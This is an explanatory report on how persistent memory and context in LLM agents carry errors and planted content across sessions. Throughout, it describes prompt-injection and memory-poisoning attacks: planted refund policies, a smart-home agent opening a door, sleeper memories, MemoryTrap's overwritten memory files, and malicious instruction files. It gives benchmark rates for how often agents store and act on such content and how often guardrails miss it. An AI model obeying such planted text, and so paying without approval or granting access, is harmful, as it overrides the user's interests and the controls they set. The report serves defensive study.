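# Context resets and persistent memory in LLM agents: how pollution carries across tasks and what limits it

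## Rounds, sessions, context and memory in an LLM agent

An LLM agent is a computer program that carries out tasks by running a large language model (LLM) in a loop with tools. The model produces text, and the surrounding program, or harness, carries out the actions specified in it, such as searches, file edits, shell commands or purchases, then feeds the results back to the model. Coding assistants, customer-service bots and smart-home controllers can all follow this design. Some agents begin every job with a blank record. Others keep notes, instruction files or searchable histories so that they can use earlier work in later jobs. This memory can also carry a mistake, an outdated note or a planted instruction from one job into an unrelated one, so anyone who builds such a system has to decide how much to carry over.

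### What the model has to work with

A language model keeps nothing between calls. Its context is the text it can read when it produces its next output, and anything it seems to remember is text that a program put there. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the interface is stateless by default, so the developer sends the full conversation history with each request. The developer can even write the model's earlier replies by hand, and the model will continue from a conversation that never took place. A beta feature keeps the conversation on Anthropic's servers until five minutes after the last request, so the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the model still depends on that text.

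OpenAI's coding agent Codex works the same way. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that each new user message goes to the model together with all earlier messages and tool calls. OpenAI keeps these requests stateless partly to serve customers who don't allow it to retain their data. The growing text eventually reaches the limit of the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) that one call can use for input and output combined.

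### The agent loop

A model cannot open a file or send an email directly. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model outputs a structured request naming a tool and its arguments, ordinary code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation.

In Bolin's example of the loop, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's message, then calls the model. The model outputs a request for a shell command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the request and the printed file to the prompt, and calls the model again. More tool calls may follow, possibly hundreds. The loop stops when the model outputs a message for the user with no tool call. If the user then says something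 is missing from the diagram, the harness appends that message to everything already in the prompt and starts the loop again.

Each prompt in this sequence starts with an exact copy of the previous one. Codex preserves this property so that the server can reuse computation from the last call. The loop therefore only adds to the context, and a web page that entered at the third call is still there at the thirtieth unless something removes it.

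### Rounds, sessions and tasks

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, formally define a round for SEAGENT, their access-control system for agents. The state of the system at any moment consists of each agent's context, the actions the agents have just requested and their replies. A round is a sequence of such states, S₀ → S₁ → … → Sₙ. It typically starts from a user's query, and at every step the system appends an agent's latest requests and reply to that agent's context. It ends at the first state in which no agent requests anything new. Messages between agents count as requests, as tool calls do, so a round with several agents continues while any of them is still passing work to another. Bolin calls much the same stretch a turn, and points out that the closing message may be a question to the user. When a round ends, control has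 therefore returned to the user, but the job may be unfinished.

In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, a study of attacks that outlast the conversation in which they begin, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a session as a bounded episode with its own temporary context. A session can contain one or more rounds, and later rounds have the transcript of earlier ones in their context. When the session ends, the system discards that history, so information can influence a later session only if it has left a trace outside the context. Discarding the context is called a context reset. A system can do this more than once a session, as SEAGENT does after every round.

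Each session contains rounds, and each round contains model calls. Tasks do not always match these units, because a task is whatever piece of work a person wants done. Reading out a message takes one round. Three unrelated errands may share a session, so that the second and third begin with leftover content from the first in the context. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a pattern for software projects that run over several sessions, in which the first session creates a progress log and a feature checklist, and every later session starts by reading those files and ends by updating them. Unwanted content can therefore carry over from one task to another through the transcript during a session and through storage after it ends.

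### Forms of persistent memory

Persistent memory is stored information that remains after a session ends and can enter a later context. Developers use the word "memory" for mechanisms that differ in who writes the content and in what has to happen before the model reads it.

The simplest form of persistent memory is a text file of standing instructions. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code describes CLAUDE.md files, where developers record build commands, naming conventions and similar rules for a project (other coding agents use an equivalent called AGENTS.md). Claude Code starts each session with a fresh context, then loads these files from the working directory and every directory above it, one after another. Files can import other files, up to four levels deep. The instructions are ordinary text in the context, and nothing enforces them. When two contradict each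 other, the model may follow either one. Anthropic therefore advises developers to remove outdated entries periodically and keep each file under 200 lines.

Claude Code also loads notes that the model itself has written, based on the user's corrections and preferences. With Anthropic's memory tool for developers, the model has to make a tool call to read such notes. In Anthropic's example, a user wants help with a customer-service ticket. The model requests a listing of its memory directory, the application returns two file names (service guidelines and refund policies), the model requests the first, and the text of that file is added to the context. The interface automatically adds an instruction to check the directory before doing anything else and to assume that a reset could come at any moment. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), warns against mixing such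 notes with approved instructions. If a file doesn't distinguish between the two, something an agent inferred halfway through a job can be given the same authority as a convention that the project's maintainers agreed on.

When a collection of past conversations, extracted facts or documents is too large to load whole, the system keeps it in a searchable database and fetches the passages that best match the current query. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Anthropic uses it to let paying users search their past chats with Claude, and the searches appear in the conversation as tool calls. Retrieval can miss relevant records. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three retrieval systems on 48 coding tasks linked to 19 records of earlier work. The best system returned 79 per cent of the records in the first retrieval of every related task, and the other two returned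 63 and 58 per cent.

Compaction deals with a single session that has outgrown its window. Once the conversation passes a set number of tokens, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened so far. According to AAIF, compaction loses details and can preserve a mistaken conclusion after the material behind it has left the context. A compaction summary lets the current session continue. It becomes persistent memory in the strict sense only when the system saves it and loads it into another session.

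Tools also hold state. A mailbox, calendar, project folder or customer database stays as the agent left it, so a later session that opens it reads what the earlier one wrote. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting state, adds records that few people would call memory, including permissions, ledgers of open commitments and partially completed purchases. A cached login credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to expire.

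### How a context comes together

Xie and colleagues write the assembly of a context as a function:

C = A(I, H, p, q)

C is the context for one model call. I is the system or developer instructions, H is the history of the current session, p is the persistent information added at this step, and q is the current input. A is the construction mechanism, the harness's rules for selecting and arranging these inputs. In the full notation, C, H, p and q each have one subscript for the session and one for the step, because they change as the agent works. A second expression, p = Access(P), distinguishes p, which the model gets to read, from P, which is everything in storage.

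Suppose a travel assistant opens its second session with the same user. I contains a rule to ask before paying. The new request, q, is for a train to Leeds on Tuesday. H starts empty. P holds forty notes from the first session. A search of P returns one note, p, which records that the user likes a seat with a table. When the model requests a timetable, the request and the result go into H, and the next C includes them. The other thirty-nine notes stay in P and don't affect the booking.

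The step from P to p is incorporation. It can be unconditional, as when a harness loads an instruction file at the start of every session, or conditional on a search, a file access or a tool call. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code a file of project rules and tested whether the agent obeyed particular ones, with four runs for each. On three of the tests, the agent obeyed in all four runs when the file was named CLAUDE.md, but in none when the same file was named AGENTS.md. The rules were in P both times, but the version they tested did not load files named AGENTS.md. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md when it finds no CLAUDE.md.

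Codex gives every item in the prompt a role that sets its nominal priority. From highest to lowest, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. Codex gathers the user's standing instructions from several sources and inserts them under the user role, the same role as the live request. An instruction saved weeks ago can therefore have the same nominal priority as something the user has just typed.

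A context reset empties H and leaves I and P unchanged. At the first call of the next session, anything from earlier work has to enter through p, unless the user pastes it into q or the developer has written it into I.

### Context pollution and prompt injection

Context pollution is content in C that distorts the current task. An attacker may have planted it, or the agent's ordinary operation can produce it by leaving mistaken, outdated or irrelevant content in C.

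Ordinary pollution does not require an attacker. Zhang and colleagues gave agents coding tasks tied to particular versions of two software libraries, Matplotlib for plotting and Torch for machine learning, and varied the documentation supplied with the tasks. Agents did worse with mismatched documentation than with none.

| Documentation supplied | Matplotlib tasks passed | Torch tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
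| Correct version only | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| None | 58.7% | 71.1% |
| Other versions only | 52.7% | 37.8% |

The experimenters supplied the wrong pages deliberately, so the figures measure the damage such pages do, but not how often they appear in everyday use.

Attackers usually use prompt injection, which is text in a request, web page or tool result that the model follows as an instruction against the user's interest. The injection is direct when it comes through the user's side of the conversation and indirect when it is in outside material, such as an email or web page, that the agent reads during a legitimate task. Prompt injection is possible because instructions and outside text reach the model in one prompt, and role labels mark which text has priority but don't guarantee that the model will follow that priority. Ji and colleagues staged an indirect injection in a smart home whose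 agent ran on IsolateGPT, a design that confines each tool to its own component. The owner asked the agent to read a message and then give a new guest access. The text retrieved in the first step contained a planted instruction, which entered the context of the component that handled the intermediate steps. That component then opened the front door, and IsolateGPT didn't flag anything.

The planted instruction was already in the agent's database when the owner made the request, and it took effect within a single round. Xie and colleagues treat how long an injection lasts separately from how it reaches the agent. A direct or indirect injection may expire with its session, or it may leave something in P that acts in a later session, through stages described in the next section. By then, what it left can be hard to distinguish from the model's own mistake. For example, a saved note that refunds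 need no approval looks the same whether an attacker planted it or the model misread a policy.

Ding and colleagues explain that if an agent discards everything between tasks, its designer can reason about one episode at a time and expect the agent to behave well when its prompt is clean and its tool calls are authorised. This reasoning fails if the agent retains state, because a filter on the current prompt may catch a bad entry but leave it in storage for the next session. But memory also lets an agent avoid repeating work and adapt to a particular user or codebase without retraining. A designer who clears the context to avoid the risk of carrying forward errors or hostile content loses that continuity. Clearing it beforehand also doesn't help against pollution that enters during the round itself, as the planted instruction did in the smart home.

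## How planted content passes from one task to a later one

Suppose a customer-service agent reads a support ticket in which an attacker falsely claims that refunds no longer need a manager's approval. The agent saves the claim as a note about company policy, and the session ends. A week later, another customer asks for a refund. The note enters the new context, and the agent pays without seeking approval, even though the attacker took no part in the second conversation.

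Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store content that will steer its later behaviour. Xie and colleagues use a narrower term, cross-session stored prompt injection, for cases in which the content also comes back in a later session and takes effect. They borrowed the name from stored cross-site scripting, a web attack in which a site saves hostile code from one visitor and later delivers it to other visitors' browsers.

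### Four stages and their rates

The refund attack has four stages. At injection, the planted claim enters the agent's context through something the agent was going to read anyway. At persistence, the system keeps the claim, or something derived from it, after the session's history is gone. At incorporation, the stored version enters a later context. At activation, it changes what the agent says or does in the way the attacker wanted. The stored version can be a paraphrase, as long as it keeps the false claim.

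Xie and colleagues assume an attacker with no special access, who can supply text through ordinary channels but cannot edit the store, alter the harness or force it to load anything. After injection the attacker depends on the agent's normal behaviour, and the attack can fail at every step. The agent may decline to save the note. It may save the note and never look it up, or look it up and follow the written policy anyway. Three rates measure how often the attack gets past each of these points:

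write rate = writes ÷ attempts

incorporation rate = incorporations ÷ writes

activation rate = activations ÷ incorporations

Each rate after the first uses the previous rate's numerator as its denominator, so multiplying the three rates gives activations ÷ attempts, the end-to-end success rate. Injection has no separate rate because the agent has already been shown the planted content when each attempt starts.

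In shopping tests, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro stored the planted content in 97.5% of attempts. The stored content reached a later context in 98.7% of those cases, and once there it had the intended effect 68.8% of the time. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall success rate of about 66.2%, or 662 out of 1,000 attempts. With the other models in the same tests, attacks failed at different stages.

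| Model | Write rate | Incorporation rate | Activation rate | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 98.7% | 68.8% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.4% | 84.6% | 88.4% | 50.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 93.7% | 77.4% | 62.1% | 44.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |

The GLM-5.1 and Llama-3.1-8B agents acted on planted content at fairly similar overall rates, but for nearly opposite reasons. The GLM agent stored the content in just over a third of attempts, then acted on it every time it was retrieved. The Llama agent stored almost all of it and acted on two-fifths of what was retrieved. Storage was the only stage at which the GLM agent offered much resistance, and an attacker who found another way to put content in its memory would bypass that stage.

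### The cross-session injection study

These figures come from a benchmark of 486 cases that Xie and colleagues published in June 2026. The cases cover online shopping, travel and finance. In each case, the attacker tries to plant a false fact, shift a preference or change an action, using one of three storage channels. The agent resembles OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's computer. In each domain, it has 11 general tools for jobs such as email, files and memory, and three tools specific to that domain.

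Every run began in a fresh sandbox, an isolated environment with its own data. The agent received the adversarial request and could write to storage. The experimenters then ended the session, discarded the conversation and kept only the sandbox's state, before opening a new session with a clean request from the victim. They detected writes by comparing the stored state before and after, and traced incorporation using records of where each piece of context came from. To detect activation, they checked tool calls against fixed rules where they could and used an LLM judge elsewhere. Human annotators agreed with that judge on over 98 per cent of a sample. They ran each case three times.

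Across the five models, attacks succeeded end to end in 41.9 per cent of attempts, with little difference between domains (40.0 per cent in finance, 40.4 in travel, 45.0 in shopping). The write, incorporation and activation rates averaged 77.4, 86.3 and 64.6 per cent. Their product is about 43 per cent, slightly more than the reported figure, because multiplying rates after averaging them generally gives a different result from multiplying them first.

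Success depended far more on the attacker's aim than on the domain. Planted facts succeeded in 73.6 per cent of attempts, altered actions in 35.5 per cent and altered preferences in 6.8 per cent. Xie and colleagues' explanation for the gap is that an agent can accept a false fact as background without giving anything up, but a planted preference has to override the criteria the agent is already using. In 52.7 per cent of the failures at activation, the agent kept its existing criteria, which fits this explanation. Individual results are less steady than the averages. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate for altered preferences in finance was 41.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 26.8 points over the three runs.

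Content in a channel that the harness loads automatically re-entered the context every time, while content that the agent had to retrieve came back in about half of cases. The agent never ran a search in 79.4 per cent of all incorporation failures, and this caused them. The false refund note would therefore be about twice as likely to reach the next session from an automatically loaded file as from a searchable store. At the write stage, 71.3 per cent of failures were explicit refusals.

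Xie and colleagues also tested four open-source guardrail models, which classify text as harmless or suspicious. The models detected between 0 and 14.8 per cent of attacks in the injection session. In the activation session, where the test covered only planted items that had already reached the context, they detected between 0.4 and 36.2 per cent. A model called PIGuard had the highest detection rate in both sessions.

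Planted notes are hard to detect partly because many of them read like ordinary information. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested four prompt-injection defences on their own memory-poisoning benchmark, MPBench. The best, PromptArmor, uses a 70-billion-parameter language model as its detector. It caught 84.4 per cent of attacks that contained explicit commands or other detectable patterns, but only 42.5 per cent of those that looked like legitimate facts or records of past work. It flagged 1 per cent of harmless inputs. Another defence, DataFilter, caught 23 per cent of attacks and flagged more than half of the harmless inputs.

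### Sleeper memories, MPBench and MemoryDojo

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied attackers who control only a document, web page or code repository that the user asks an assistant to read. In what the researchers call sleeper memory poisoning, this content causes the assistant to save a fabricated memory about the user, which goes unused until a later request makes it relevant. They used 700 pairs of documents and attack goals, with documents from 15 kinds of source, such as news articles, legal filings and code. The goal concerned the assistant's conversation in 500 pairs and its actions in the other 200. They tested six models, each in two setups. In one, the model wrote its own memories with a tool, and in the other, a separate memory manager watched the conversation and decided what to keep.

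The researchers tested later sessions separately from the write test, using 400 goals and requests that were either related or unrelated to the planted memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had stored only 15 of the memories about actions, too few to measure what happened next, so they gave every model a balanced set of poisoned memories, regardless of what it had stored itself.

Dash and colleagues ran MPBench's 3,240 attack cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. Both agents used the model GPT-OSS-120B, so the differences between them come from their design and settings. After each task, a judge searched the agent's store for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. The researchers then asked the agent a related question in a follow-up session.

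These experiments cover one later session. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) follows agents through longer sequences of work in office software, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. It alters the result of a single tool call, then continues with ordinary tasks while the memory keeps updating. The benchmark has 155 sequences, the longest with 60 task sessions, and runs them on five memory systems: A-MEM, which links notes to one another; Graphiti, which stores relations between entities; Letta, which keeps memory in layers; Mem0, which extracts facts; and Memora, which links facts to the episodes they came from.

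### Why the results differ

Much of the variation comes from how readily an agent writes to memory. HERMES stored the planted content in 66.7 per cent of MPBench cases, while OpenClaw stored it in 34.3 per cent. The gap was widest for plausible facts with no command attached, which HERMES stored in 64.5 per cent of cases and OpenClaw in 8.3 per cent. Dash and colleagues attribute this to HERMES's more permissive rule about what to keep and to its compaction threshold of only 2,200 characters, which hostile input can easily reach. HERMES also turns completed tasks into reusable procedures. If a task contained a planted step, the procedure can contain it too, and HERMES counts each later run that finishes without an error as evidence that the procedure works.

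In the sleeper study, GPT-5.5 stored the fabricated memory in 99.8 per cent of the conversational cases when it managed its own memory and in 75.0 per cent with the separate manager. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 64.2 and 13.6 per cent. These rates depend on the test setup and the attacker's method as well as the model. GPT-5.5 stored the memory less often when Pulipaka and colleagues ran it with document formats and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini. An older attack, which hides the instruction in a fake user review, got GPT-5.5 to store the memory in only 4.2 per cent of the same cases.

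In MemoryDojo, the harness sends a record of every session, including the text of tool results, to the memory system, so the agent doesn't decide whether to save anything. Before the researchers tuned the attacks, four of the five memory systems each retained some trace of the planted text in at least 97.9 per cent of single-domain runs. Mem0 did so in only 60.8 per cent, possibly because it reduces a session to extracted facts. Yang and colleagues also counted fragments that preserve only part of the meaning, whereas Pulipaka and colleagues required the saved memory to match the attacker's goal.

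Whether planted content reaches a later session depends on how the agent reads its memory. HERMES loads a snapshot of its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw has to call a search tool. When the planted instruction had been successfully written to memory, it influenced the follow-up session in 64.7 per cent of cases on HERMES and 17.4 per cent on OpenClaw. Xie and colleagues found the same contrast between loading and searching, although the MPBench figures combine incorporation with activation and so aren't incorporation rates.

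Where retrieval is selective, planted content is more likely to return when the later request is on a related subject. The memory manager in the sleeper study returned the poisoned entry for 90 to 98 per cent of related requests, but for only 3 to 18 per cent of unrelated ones. Planted text can also stay in storage without ever reaching the model. In one banking run, Graphiti saved the payload exactly, but the relations it returned for the query left it out. Competition from harmless memories also reduced retrieval. When Yang and colleagues first filled memory with about 48 sessions of ordinary chat, the share of later sessions in which Letta returned planted content fell from 55.7 to 7.9 per cent, and the agent carried out the attack in none of those sessions.

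In the sleeper study, once a poisoned memory was retrieved for a related request, it affected behaviour in 42 to 85 per cent of conversational tests and 60 to 89 per cent of action tests. It worked best when it resembled a useful constraint or preference, which the assistant could follow while still appearing to do what the user wanted. This seems to conflict with the 6.8 per cent that Xie and colleagues reported for preferences, but the difference probably comes from the tasks. Their preference attacks had to override the criteria for a constrained choice, whereas an invented taste or working habit may not conflict with any instruction.

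The published success rates also count different things.

| Experiment | Reported rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-session study | 41.9% | Attacker's aim achieved in the later session | All valid attempts |
| Sleeper study | 60–89% | Action reflects the poisoned memory | Related sessions that had retrieved it |
| MPBench, "attack success" | 50.5% | Planted instruction found in storage | All attack cases |
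| MPBench, "retrieval success" | 41.1% | Later response reflects the instruction | Cases with a successful write |
| MemoryDojo, reach by run | 14.5–45.7% | Aim achieved in at least one later session | All runs |
| MemoryDojo, reach by task | 7.8–21.0% | Aim achieved | All later sessions |

The MemoryDojo figures in the table are for GPT-5.6-Luna, with untuned attacks and tasks within one domain. They differ from what Yang and colleagues call "attack success rate", which measures the effect in the session where the planted text first appears. That rate can badly understate later effects. With attacks tuned against Graphiti, 4.3 per cent of runs carried out the attacker's aim in that first session, but 30.1 per cent did so in at least one later session.

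MPBench shows that the write rate, the share of planted instructions an agent stores, can be misleading on its own. One class of attack plants an instruction that takes effect when the user gives a natural "yes" during the task. OpenClaw stored it in 67.9 per cent of cases and HERMES in 76.0 per cent. Multiplying these rates by the share of stored instructions that later had an effect gives end-to-end success rates of about 9 per cent for OpenClaw and 70 per cent for HERMES.

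The two rates can be multiplied because the second covers only the cases that passed the first stage. Multiplying rates from separate tests is less reliable. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the stages interfere with one another. Across four existing attacks and four memory systems, making planted content easier to retrieve lowered the average write rate from 59.4 to 47.3 per cent. Rewriting during storage also cut retrieval from 93.1 to 77.9 per cent. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore also calculated coupled end-to-end rates. For related requests, these ranged from 41.0 to 73.9 per cent for conversation and from 3.0 to 66.0 per cent for actions, depending on the model. For unrelated requests, they never exceeded 5 per cent.

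The experiments used different models, attacks and memory systems, so the 41.9 per cent from the cross-session study does not show that its attacks were weaker than those in the sleeper study, or that its agents were safer than HERMES. Comparisons within each experiment are still informative, and MPBench's is the cleanest because both agents ran the same model. Its realism is more limited, because for email, Slack and web browsing, Dash and colleagues placed the planted content beside the user's request in a block labelled as external data, so the agent did not fetch it with a tool.

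### The access that earlier attacks needed

AgentPoison (Chen et al., 2024) poisons an agent's memory or knowledge base. Xie and colleagues point out that it assumes the attacker can modify the store directly. An intruder or a dishonest administrator might have that access, but someone who can only send an email or publish a web page would not.

Dong and colleagues removed this requirement with MINJA. The attacker submits ordinary queries, and the agent itself saves the resulting records. Zang and colleagues note that the attacker's queries must still reach a store that the victim's agent also reads, such as one shared by several users. If each user has a separate store (a later section covers how systems keep stores apart), the attacker's records stay in the attacker's own store. Dash and colleagues left shared stores out of MPBench because they considered them a stronger assumption about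 the attacker.

SpAIware, by Herrador and Rehberger, showed the problem in a deployed product. An attacker could use outside content to plant instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, and ChatGPT would pick them up in later conversations. The attacker only had to get the user's assistant to read the content, and needed neither direct access to the memory store nor a shared one.

Later experiments mostly adopt that weaker attacker, and some have gone back to live products. Pulipaka and colleagues tested only the write stage, trying 25 attacks by hand on each of three public web interfaces. The assistant saved the planted memory 24 times on ChatGPT, 24 on Claude and 22 on Kimi. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the results are evidence that the attacks carry over to real products but don't measure how often a fresh attempt would work.

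### How one entry reaches other sessions, users and agents

A poisoned entry can affect many sessions because the system keeps loading or retrieving it. It can also lead to new entries. If an agent reads a planted instruction to forward invoices and then forwards one, the memory system may save the record of that session as an example of how to handle invoices. Yang and colleagues kept retrieved memories out of the records they saved, so new copies could come only from the agent's actions and replies or from the memory system rewriting older entries.

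Copies of planted content still appeared in all five systems. With untuned attacks, between 18 and 40 per cent of the sessions that retrieved planted content received at least one copy, with or without the original. With attacks tuned to the memory system, the range was 37 to 63 per cent. Deleting the original entry would leave these copies in place. Several entries that agree may also make the instruction look like established practice. In sequences that mixed all four domains, content planted for one domain also affected tasks in other domains in four of the five systems, though less often than tasks in its own. In most systems the effect faded as sessions accumulated, but in Letta it stayed at around 15 per cent of tasks more than 30 sessions later.

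The best-documented case in a commercial coding agent is MemoryTrap, which Cisco researchers found in Claude Code. The attack began when a user asked the agent to set up a project from a repository. The agent offered to install the packages the project needed, and the user approved. An installation script in one package then ran with the user's permissions. It overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine, as well as the global settings for hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points, in this case before every prompt. It also changed the user's shell configuration so that automatic memory would switch back on if the user had disabled it.

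The version that Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of the memory files into the system prompt, where they carried high authority. The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin each reply with a particular phrase, and Claude followed it on every prompt. They then planted bad security advice. When asked where to store an API key (a secret credential for an online service), Claude recommended putting it in a source file that the project would share, without any warning.

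MemoryTrap differs from the attacks in the benchmarks at the persistence stage because the script, not the model, wrote to the store. An agent that refuses every suspicious request to save a memory would have been just as exposed. An ordinary malicious package effectively gave the attacker the direct access that AgentPoison assumes. According to Cisco, Anthropic's position is that the user and any script running as the user are allowed to change settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install. Anthropic nevertheless changed Claude Code in version 2.1.50 to stop putting user memories in the system prompt. The change lowers the authority of a poisoned file, but a malicious script can still write one.

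Cisco showed that planted content persisted across one user's projects, sessions and reboots. In Help Net Security's interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco's Idan Habler described how it could spread further. A system that shares memory between users may bring an entry from one person's conversation into another's. An agent may also pass the entry to a subagent, a second agent that does part of the job for it. If the subagent trusts what it receives, the original source becomes hard to trace. When coding agents are used, bad code or instructions that reach a shared repository also reach colleagues. These routes are plausible given how such systems share information, but Cisco didn't measure any of them.

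Habler, who discovered MemoryTrap, also co-leads the entry on memory and context poisoning in a list of the ten main agent risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. He presents MemoryTrap as a direct example of that entry in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, so the classification is not an independent assessment.

### Use outside research

Some companies already try to plant memories in people's AI assistants for commercial gain. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts designed to influence what assistants remember, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. The companies typically hid the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asked for the summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted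 source. Website owners could add such buttons with freely available tools.

All of the companies were real businesses, and Microsoft found no hackers or scammers among them. The effect of their attempts varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Microsoft counted attempts and published no success rate, so its findings show that companies are trying to poison memory for promotion, but not how many users' assistants they have influenced.

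There is also evidence of plainly criminal use, mostly from companies that sell security services. *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026), by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, reports malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, known as skills, in active use, some of which change what the agent will do the next time it starts. Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign* (2026) describes a campaign that the security company Socket traced through more than 34 malicious software packages. The packages stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and planted altered instruction files for coding agents, including CLAUDE.md files.

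Another security company, Forever Security, says it found a malicious AGENTS.md file in the downloads folder of a customer's computer, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. The file contained instructions for agents to install malware and steal login tokens. The company stopped the attack before it did significant damage. It suspected that the file came from a compromised website but could not confirm this. It later reproduced the attack with Codex and Claude Code.

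In the criminal cases with instruction files, the attacker puts a file where an agent will load it, so the attacker doesn't need to get the model to save anything. The links Microsoft found depend on the assistant saving the planted memory itself, but they came from companies promoting their own products and websites.

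## How errors and outdated notes carry over without an attacker

The attacks in the previous section worked because agents save some of what they read and act on it later. Agents do the same with their own mistakes and with notes that were true when written but no longer are. A filter that searches for hostile text won't catch an ordinary error.

### Four ways a later task goes wrong

An old instruction can override a new one. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, how to call a Python function defined inside another function. The model wrote a tutorial. When the user then asked it to reflect on its response, it wrote much the same tutorial again. When the researchers removed the first tutorial from the context, the model at least attempted a reflection.

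A model can also treat its own false statement as fact. The same model received a maths problem in pieces, beginning with an 80-foot tree. It assumed the tree was a cylinder 10 inches across, although the user had not mentioned a diameter, and calculated a volume. Every later step used that volume or a number derived from it, and four turns later the model concluded that the planks from the tree would sell for $97.80. Without its earlier replies in the context, the model reached the correct answer of $96.

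Other notes are correct when the agent writes them but later become outdated. Suppose a coding agent records the command that runs a project's tests, and the maintainers later replace that command. Nothing in the note shows that it is out of date. Ding and colleagues point out in their survey that an old summary can override fresh evidence because it matches the search more closely. The risk is greater for stored procedures, since the agent executes them. The survey also cites a benchmark that repeatedly updates the agent's environment. Agents averaged well under 40 per cent at keeping their memory in line with the changes. The tests with mismatched software documentation in the first section showed that material like this can be worse than none.

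Finally, an agent can copy a past solution into a task it doesn't fit. In another of Huang and colleagues' examples, a user first asked for code to split a table of texts into segments, and later for a different function for a single piece of text. With the earlier code in its context, the model reused most of it and never wrote the function the user wanted. It wrote the right function when a one-sentence summary replaced each of its earlier replies.

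Errors can also build on one another. In a real conversation with GPT-4, a user wanted a program to keep a population of exactly 10 individuals. The model's first fix left 2, its second left 8 and its third left 2 again. The model rearranged the same formula each time and never examined the function that was causing the problem. The user gave up and asked for a summary to paste into a new chat, which amounts to a manual context reset.

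### What happened when researchers removed past replies

Huang and colleagues tested whether models need their earlier replies. They took 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 rounds from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM. GPT-5.2 and three open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model) answered the user's messages from the second round onwards, once with the full history and once with each of four reduced versions. GPT-5 compared each reduced-history answer with the full-history answer on quality and how well it stayed on topic. The researchers counted a reduced version as comparable to the full history if it did better, if their confidence intervals overlapped, or if the gap between the intervals was no more than 10 percentage points.

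| History the model could read | Comparable quality | Comparable focus |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 models | 4 of 4 models |
| Last exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User's messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| None | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Removing all of the models' past replies lowered quality for Qwen3-4B and for GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the test. The loss came mainly from follow-up messages. If a user complains that the second reference in a list is wrong, a model that cannot see the list may not be able to tell which reference the user means. But 36.4 per cent of the users' messages were new, self-contained requests, and on those the two models did about as well without their past replies.

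In this main test, the replies in the history came from the original chats, so another model had written most of them. When the researchers repeated the test with each model's own replies, the DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS-20B gave better answers without those replies in the history, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still gave better answers with them. One researcher checked 80 of GPT-5's judgements by hand and agreed with 92.5 per cent of the judgements about quality.

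Each problem in the maths test had a known answer, so the results didn't depend on a judge's preferences. The test used 103 school-level word problems from an earlier study by Laban and colleagues, who had found that 15 models did much worse when the details of a problem arrived over several turns. Removing the models' past replies recovered part of the lost accuracy. In one problem, GPT-5.2 had to add up the tea drunk by two groups of students. It correctly worked out a provisional answer from the first group, then left that group out when the second group's details arrived and answered 10.5 gallons instead of 12. Without its provisional answer in the context, it got 12. But these problems favour removal, because the user's messages contain everything needed to solve them.

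Deciding which replies to remove is harder in an ordinary conversation. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict when the judge would prefer an answer based on the full history. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was only 0.61 out of 1. Filtering replies with the classifier barely reduced quality, but most of the history was kept.

### How reliable the 14 per cent figure is

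Huang and colleagues use "context pollution" more narrowly than this report does, to mean harm caused by a model's own earlier replies. To estimate how common this is, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 examine 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 WildChat conversations and told it to flag only carry-over that was clearly harmful or incorrect. It flagged 104 replies (14.3 per cent) across 59 of the conversations.

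| What carried over from an earlier reply | Replies flagged |
|---|---|
| A task, story or assumption that the new instruction had replaced | 39 |
| Incorrect code, or code in the wrong language | 30 |
| A false fact | 27 |
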